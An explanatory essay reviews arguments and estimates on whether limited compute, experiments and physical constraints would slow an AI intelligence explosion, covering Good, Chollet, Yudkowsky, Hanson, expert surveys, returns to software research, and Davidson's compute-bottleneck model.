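# Would compute, experiments and physical limits bottleneck an AI intelligence explosion?

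## What is an intelligence explosion, and why might the outside world hold it back?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and AI progress keeps accelerating as a result. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an acceleration that would fit years of advances into months or less. The group, which includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks governments should start preparing now.

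Much of the doubt concerns the parts of AI research other than thinking. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, time for the tests to run, data, electricity, and chip factories. An AI that thinks faster than people doesn't automatically get more of any of these. Chan and colleagues themselves list such obstacles: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks resist automation, and some steps are slow (a large training run can take three months or more).

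### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations. That prediction was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

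As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good assumes that the design step can be repeated, so that a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It leads to an explosion only if the steps get bigger or quicker. If each improvement were instead half the size of the last, the total gain would never exceed a fixed limit.

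The philosopher David Thorstad shows how strong that requirement is in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must stop the growth, and the useful question is how much intelligence increases before that happens.

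Good also implicitly assumed that designing is the hard part. But somebody has to build the design and test it, and both steps depend on the outside world.

### Three feedback loops, and what the chips are for

AI could speed up its own improvement by finding better algorithms and training methods, by designing better chips, or by helping to make more chips. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can use an improved model to work on the next improvement almost immediately. Hardware gains typically take years, because a new chip design has to be manufactured and a large increase in the number of chips requires new factories, with their machinery and power supply. Most of the recent debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive progress on a fixed stock of chips.

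The problem is the "fixed stock". AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train models, to run them, and to test research ideas on smaller or partial training runs. This third use, called experiment compute, is larger than most people expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only some $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Running models cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 are $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for running models.

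Automated researchers would use this stock of compute both to think and to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. But these automated researchers would have to share whatever chips were left for experiments.

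### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in November 2017. He objected that people who expect an intelligence explosion picture intelligence as a brain in a jar, which someone could make arbitrarily intelligent without changing its surroundings.

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. Under the "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics, no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that every real intelligence is specialised for the life its owner leads, whether as an octopus or a human. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He adds that children who grow up outside human society don't develop human intelligence.

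If minds are fitted to situations, Chollet argues, improving the mind alone soon stops helping. He compares it to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve the great open problems or gain exceptional power, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few ways to use their gifts. At present, he writes, "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". Civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and billions of people, is designing AI, which no single brain has ever done. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor.

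The last part of the essay, on friction, matters most for the question of limits. Chollet writes that self-improving systems are common. Better robots build better robots, empires use conquests to conquer more, and invested money earns more money. None of these systems explodes, because when one part improves, other parts become the bottleneck. Science is his main example. As knowledge grows, researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate. The number of people and machines working on science has risen enormously, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In Chollet's reading, exponentially growing effort produces roughly linear progress.

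### How well the case holds up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known proponent of the explosion idea, replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The reply seems decisive on general intelligence. The theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without patterns, but the real world has patterns. One mind can be more general than another without being good at everything, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a coin of unknown bias. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two in three. This rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than one that always answers 73%. A person who can also spot a repeating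 heads-tails-tails pattern is more general still.

The modest power of human geniuses is also weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other brains, so we can infer little from him about machines that differ from us by such factors. Chimpanzees could have made the same mistake by judging the power of intelligence from the smartest chimpanzee, and they would have underestimated humans. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and surpassed the best human play in three days.

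AlphaGo Zero proves less than he wants, however, because the whole environment of Go fits inside a computer. The rules are exact, a practice game requires only compute, and the winner is clear at the end. Chollet's point still raises the question of how much AI research is like that, and quite a lot of it is. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can rapidly test changes to AI software and see which ones help, whereas biology may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the real world. But testing an AI idea still takes chips and time.

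Yudkowsky more or less concedes this. He replies to Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI by imagining AI researchers sped up a thousandfold while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress would go about 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. If the computers were a thousand times faster and the researchers unchanged, he guesses that progress would go at most five times faster. He has no data for either guess. Still, a leading advocate of the explosion expected limited computing to remove 95% of the speed-up, and thought the remainder was plenty. His general complaint is that Chollet argues that there is a limit, then assumes without argument that it is near.

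Yudkowsky says any graph of world economic output falsifies Chollet's claim about linear progress, although he broadly agrees that recent science has been roughly linear and blames human bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak liked parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that intelligence alone rarely made anyone influential, but he disagreed about linear progress. He wrote that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computers help physicists. Barak expected this to continue through ever better tools and saw little use in treating machines as a rival species.

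Part of this disagreement comes from measuring progress in different units. Thorstad's examples suggest that Chollet is right that friction rises but wrong that progress is linear. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chip capacity kept doubling about every two years because companies kept adding researchers and money. So progress can stay exponential for decades despite rising friction if effort grows fast enough. People had to supply the extra effort in those industries, whereas better AI would supply it in an intelligence explosion. The outcome would then depend on what economists call the returns to software research.

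Chollet doesn't appear to have changed his conclusion. In 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he still held that tweaking a brain makes no sense without a matching body and environment. Later he put more weight on the argument that intelligence has an optimum, so improving it is like making a ball rounder. He added that people can already get most of a machine's advantages, such as its memory, from external tools. This is disputable, because a notebook stores facts without letting anyone hold more of them in mind at once. Even if the argument were right, it would limit how clever each AI researcher could be but leave open how many copies could work and how fast.

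### Hanson: no single project can run away

In a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter said that its only valid argument was the passage on bottlenecks, and that this was basically Robin Hanson's argument. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 on the blog they then shared. His argument is similar to Chollet's but narrower. He doubts that one project could take off and leave everyone else behind. He does not dispute that growth could be fast, and has modelled economies that grow far faster than today's once computers can do human work.

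The reasoning comes from the history of technology, where most improvement has come from many small innovations that spread between firms and trades through sales, copying and leaks. A project that went its own way would have to match what the rest of the world produces together, including the chips and tools it depends on. In a 2011 blog post, Hanson mocked the idea that one project could manage this. He imagined someone discovering a theory of "betterness", using it to become better at everything, and so improving the theory too. Nobody fears a betterness explosion, because betterness is a label for thousands of unrelated things, and Hanson suspects that intelligence is much the same.

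Yudkowsky answers that minds are bad at combining their efforts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game of chess against thousands of people, coordinated online under four strong players, and won. Humans spent centuries studying Go, and one program surpassed them in days. He adds that an agent clever enough to design its own molecular machinery would need very little from the rest of the economy.

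The chess and Go examples don't settle much, because building AI depends on supply chains and those games don't. Later developments don't fit either man's view well. A single general model now writes code, drafts research ideas and helps design its successor, which looks unlike Hanson's collection of separate tools. But no developer has pulled far ahead of the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Hanson's argument seems strongest for chip-making, which takes many firms in many countries, and weaker for software research inside one company that already has its chips.

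### What AI researchers have thought

The largest survey on the question is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which records opinion as of October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. It asked each respondent one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

The first group read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. The argument added that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 9% said the argument was quite likely to be "broadly correct", 20% said likely, 24% about even, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely.

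The other two groups were told to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one group, 298 people gave the chance that global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)", with a median of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. In the other, 282 people gave the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10% and 60% over the same periods. Most respondents expected a large speed-up eventually but doubted that it would come within two years. The first two questions are about technology as a whole, so a respondent could expect AI research to speed up greatly while factories and laboratories lagged, and still answer "unlikely".

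Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey's sample in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, suggesting that busy senior people ignore such invitations. She has a point, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as those invited overall. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, found that most groups responded at similar rates.

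Newer evidence is thinner. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 they invited. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through referrals and professional contacts. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants attributed this difference to first-hand experience of fast progress inside the companies, others to the companies' need to impress investors. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Some participants saw compute as an engineering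 problem that more building would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier.

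## Do improvements in AI software come fast enough to feed on themselves?

Opinions about an intelligence explosion differ partly because nobody knows how quickly research on AI software runs into diminishing returns. A better algorithm lets a company run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. But it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement, and slows if it grows more slowly.

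### A toy example

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Now suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

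If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, each is a quarter shorter than the one before. The second doubling takes 3 papers and 1.5 months. The third takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in a little over a month. However many doublings there are, they all fit into 8 months.

Eth and Davidson describe the difference with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the number of papers triples with each software doubling, r is about 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same two months. The researcher Carl Shulman made an earlier version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

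Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months, and that full automation of AI research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

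### Why the threshold is 1

The toy example is a simple case of a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is research effort, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The constant θ only sets the overall speed.

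When efficiency doubles, ideas become harder to find, so research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the growth rate the same. In an ordinary industry, companies have to hire the extra researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, then research effort is E = cA, so doubling efficiency A also doubles research effort. That is more than enough if β/λ is below 1, which means r = λ/β is above 1. Putting E = cA into Jones's law gives a growth rate of θ c^λ A^(λ−β), which likewise rises with A only when λ is larger than β.

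The weak point is the formula E = cA. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that it treats thinking as the only input to research. If researchers also need experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they require, the formula overstates the case for an explosion.

### What the estimates show

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test each change and estimate how many rating points it adds. Epoch AI converted these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but close enough that the true value could be above it.

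For other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing in each field, so it was in effect estimating r from one data point per field. Its median estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The median estimates for three other fields were also above 1. Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most because Stockfish has detailed records of effort and results, and it treats that figure as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion.

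These estimates involve a trade-off between data quality and relevance. A chess program is very different from a language model, and the number of tests measures experiments more than thinking. But the vision figure has a similar problem, since it measures the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one.

r does at least seem to be higher for software than for most research. Epoch AI estimates it at about 0.25 for the US economy, compared with an earlier published estimate of 0.32. But Davidson earlier estimated about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Eth and Davidson think both figures may be somewhat too high.

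Eth and Davidson then raise the software estimates for two reasons. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add to the gains from better training, and software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They think each of these could as much as double r, and arrive at a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Researchers would no longer get a growing supply of compute for experiments. They would also stop getting new generations of chips, each of which has let them try methods that only work at a larger scale, where the easy improvements had not yet been found. With fixed chips, they would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scale.

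These adjustments rest on judgement rather than measurement, and the final range extends well above and below the threshold. Eth and Davidson still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if AI automates the research. They say r must eventually fall because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability.

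The newest estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's law lets quantity replace quality without limit. The law implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks if only the work per chip improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only the share improves.

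Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and a return of 1.07 for work per chip, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. The most useful result may be that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

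### How much of the progress came from chips

Most of these estimates relate progress to the number of researchers or papers. But those researchers also had more and more chips to work with, which explains some of the progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked out in 2025 how much this matters.

They used figures for leading AI companies, mainly OpenAI, since late 2022. Algorithmic efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, spending on compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. (These are continuous growth rates, so 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year.) Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute takes about two-thirds of the research budget and staff the other third. If companies spend their money sensibly, these shares also show how much each input contributes. Total research input therefore grew at

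2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or about 0.96.

The return of 0.96 is close to 1, but it applies when researchers and chips grow together. If the supply of chips is fixed, only the research workforce grows, and it has a third of the weight in total research input. Doubling the number of automated researchers then multiplies that input by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The effective return falls to a third of 0.96, or about 0.32.

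Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from counts of published papers, and Tadepalli lists the results as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The same correction reduces these to 0.63 and 0.42. Their conclusion that the correction pushes all of their estimates below 1 therefore holds for the central figures, but the top of the language-model range, 3.21, would still be 1.07 after the correction.

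If the two-thirds share is right, r has to be above 3 before a software intelligence explosion can start. This is a serious problem for the optimistic estimates, but it depends on what is held fixed. Ho and Whitfill hold the number of chips constant. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms should also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments each year. The whole return would remain if the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as efficiency rose, but only a third of it would remain if that compute didn't fall at all. The correction also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing compute to some degree, which may be too optimistic.

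The underlying data are poor as well. A count of language papers misses the work that language-model researchers borrow from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that the standard language-model design relies on. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities, where both have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

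### How useful each new model has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask more directly how much a slightly better model would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself with no more chips or people. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is a small step, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

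Their condition for software improvements to feed on themselves is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is around 6.5. The third is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point, which has to be larger than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. The next point takes about 15% more efficient software, so the last point has to make research about 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

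To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

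Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and engineers' work is only part of research. The AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such effects hard to judge. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% a point.

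But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, while one of the newer estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold annual gain. If research effort still triples, a tenfold gain would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from the engineers' survey. The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps as much on a small stock of chips as on a large one. There is evidence that recent algorithms have helped most at large scale. If so, progress on fixed chips would be harder than the calculation implies.

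The paper predicts that the productivity gain per point will keep rising. As a research tool, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 far more than GPT-2 improved on GPT-1. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% gain per point is also an average over more than a year, so if most of the benefit came with the last few points, each of those raised productivity by more than 9%.

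AI companies could settle much of this question with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It would also take little effort to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

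### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The closest look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

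METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

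Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

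A doubled pace makes it hard to argue that AI contributes little to its own development, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. Better tools can double a company's speed once without making it keep accelerating. A self-sustaining loop needs each gain to produce a further gain in speed without more staff or chips, and the AI companies have been adding both. Engineers' productivity rose fourfold and their code output eightfold, but the pace of model improvement only doubled, which suggests that something other than coding now limits it.

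AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like that can raise the rate of progress once, whether people or AI invented it. METR also thinks that causes other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

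OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), two weeks after METR's assessment. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Success varied widely around that average, with the agents completing 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of the harder coding tasks involved in running models.

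Sceptics think the remaining tasks are the ones that matter. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) observes that METR's evidence comes largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that companies train their models on the same kind of task. Salvaggio contrasts this with a study in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents built working experiments but kept following approaches that had plainly failed, and made poor use of feedback. This is a real weakness in today's agents, although the same companies' models were also bad at most coding tasks not long ago.

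AI's uneven abilities can produce a burst of progress that stops by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary steps whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each step uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of a thousand reduces the total by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. The loop could pass the threshold for a while, then fall back below it until AI learned to improve the other step.

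## Would a fixed supply of chips stop AI from speeding up its own research?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) lowers its estimates of r to account for a fixed supply of chips. This adjustment assumes that extra thinking can always partly make up for missing compute. If it can't, research has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers are working on it.

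### The top speed of research

Tom Davidson works out this top speed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He borrows a formula that economists use for production with workers and machines:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is thinking and Y is the pace of software progress. Each is measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The weight α reflects how much compute matters, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well thinking can replace compute. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

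Suppose compute stays at 1 and thinking (L) grows without limit. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace of research approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. The ceiling is about 6 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today, for different amounts of thinking on the same chips.

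| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The rows hardly differ for the first tenfold increase in thinking, so a company at that stage would have trouble telling a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling.

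The ceiling depends quite a lot on α, which Davidson treats as less important. If α is two-thirds instead of a half, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess about research budgets, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls below 3.

Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When most tasks become fast and cheap, the slowest essential task limits overall progress. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the idea into a model of AI and economic growth in 2017, and Davidson's compute-centric *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses the same logic. Tadepalli applies the idea to research tasks that AI can't yet do. With σ at 0.61, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold if it covered half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90%.

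### Why sceptics expect an early limit

The sceptics' best-known estimate of σ is 0.7, for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a top speed of about 5. They conclude that a bottleneck this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't reconstruct how they got that figure. But if the top speed is 5, AI research could still speed up until it did five years' work in one, but no more.

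Erdil and Barnett also note that, of the kinds of software they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Earlier work for Epoch AI by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. These patterns suggest that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett admit that they can't show how far thinking could replace experiments. Staff numbers at leading AI companies were also growing fast, so it's hard to say which input drove the progress.

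Programmers have automated much of their own work, with software libraries and more recently with AI tools. Erdil and Barnett's last piece of evidence is that this brought only marginal benefits for research. But METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests a larger benefit.

Erdil turned these doubts into a forecast in April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. His median estimate was that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and thought a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if they failed.

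No tenfold acceleration has happened yet, and most of the decade remains. But Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithms until AI had automated much of the economy, and METR's estimate suggests that he had the order wrong. In a 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives still reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment. Erdil also expected growth in AI revenue to slow, but AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. Events have moved faster than he expected, but they don't test his main claim because companies have kept adding chips.

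### Why Davidson expects a late limit

Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates are also short-run. In the long run, ρ seems to be closer to 0. Charles Jones suggests this is because people invent new methods to suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

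His more important objection is that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. A smarter researcher chooses better experiments, so gets more out of the same compute. In the formula, this has the same effect as raising K, so making each experiment twice as useful doubles the top speed. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times.

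Eight guesses are weak evidence, but *TasteVal* (2026) offers a more direct measurement. It compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, roughly the skill of knowing which experiments are worth running. It estimates that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed about 8. In a forecasting model that Kokotajlo helped to build, this raises the chance from 51% to 88% that better taste alone could sustain an acceleration. That result relies on assumptions about the parts of research taste that the test doesn't cover, but it still suggests that Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 9% with a threshold of 15% is too pessimistic, because they left taste out.

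Davidson also notes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, both inputs to the formula double, so Y would double whatever the value of ρ and the bottleneck would disappear.

A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of frontier-scale experiments, which depends only on the chips. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the world can now run fewer such experiments, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute. He adds that developers need only one good route to better AI. If large experiments need too much compute, developers might make progress with small ones, with better tools around existing models, or with AI-generated training data.

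Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This rests partly on his intuition that a top speed below 10 is implausible, though he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low one. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

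If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five orders of magnitude would normally take more than ten years, so meeting this definition would require progress to average over ten times its current pace. That is impossible at ρ = −0.4, while at ρ = −0.2 it takes a little over 1,000 times as much thinking, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues expect about a thousandfold increase from full automation. So whether Davidson's scenario is possible depends on whether we use his ρ or the manufacturing one.

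Two widely read forecasts answer the compute objection with the idea that AI could make better use of limited compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a million times more research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster, because compute for experiments would run short. But he found it hard to believe that automated researchers couldn't use that compute at least ten times better, by thinking longer before each experiment, avoiding bugs and running smaller tests. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, relies on AI developing better research taste.

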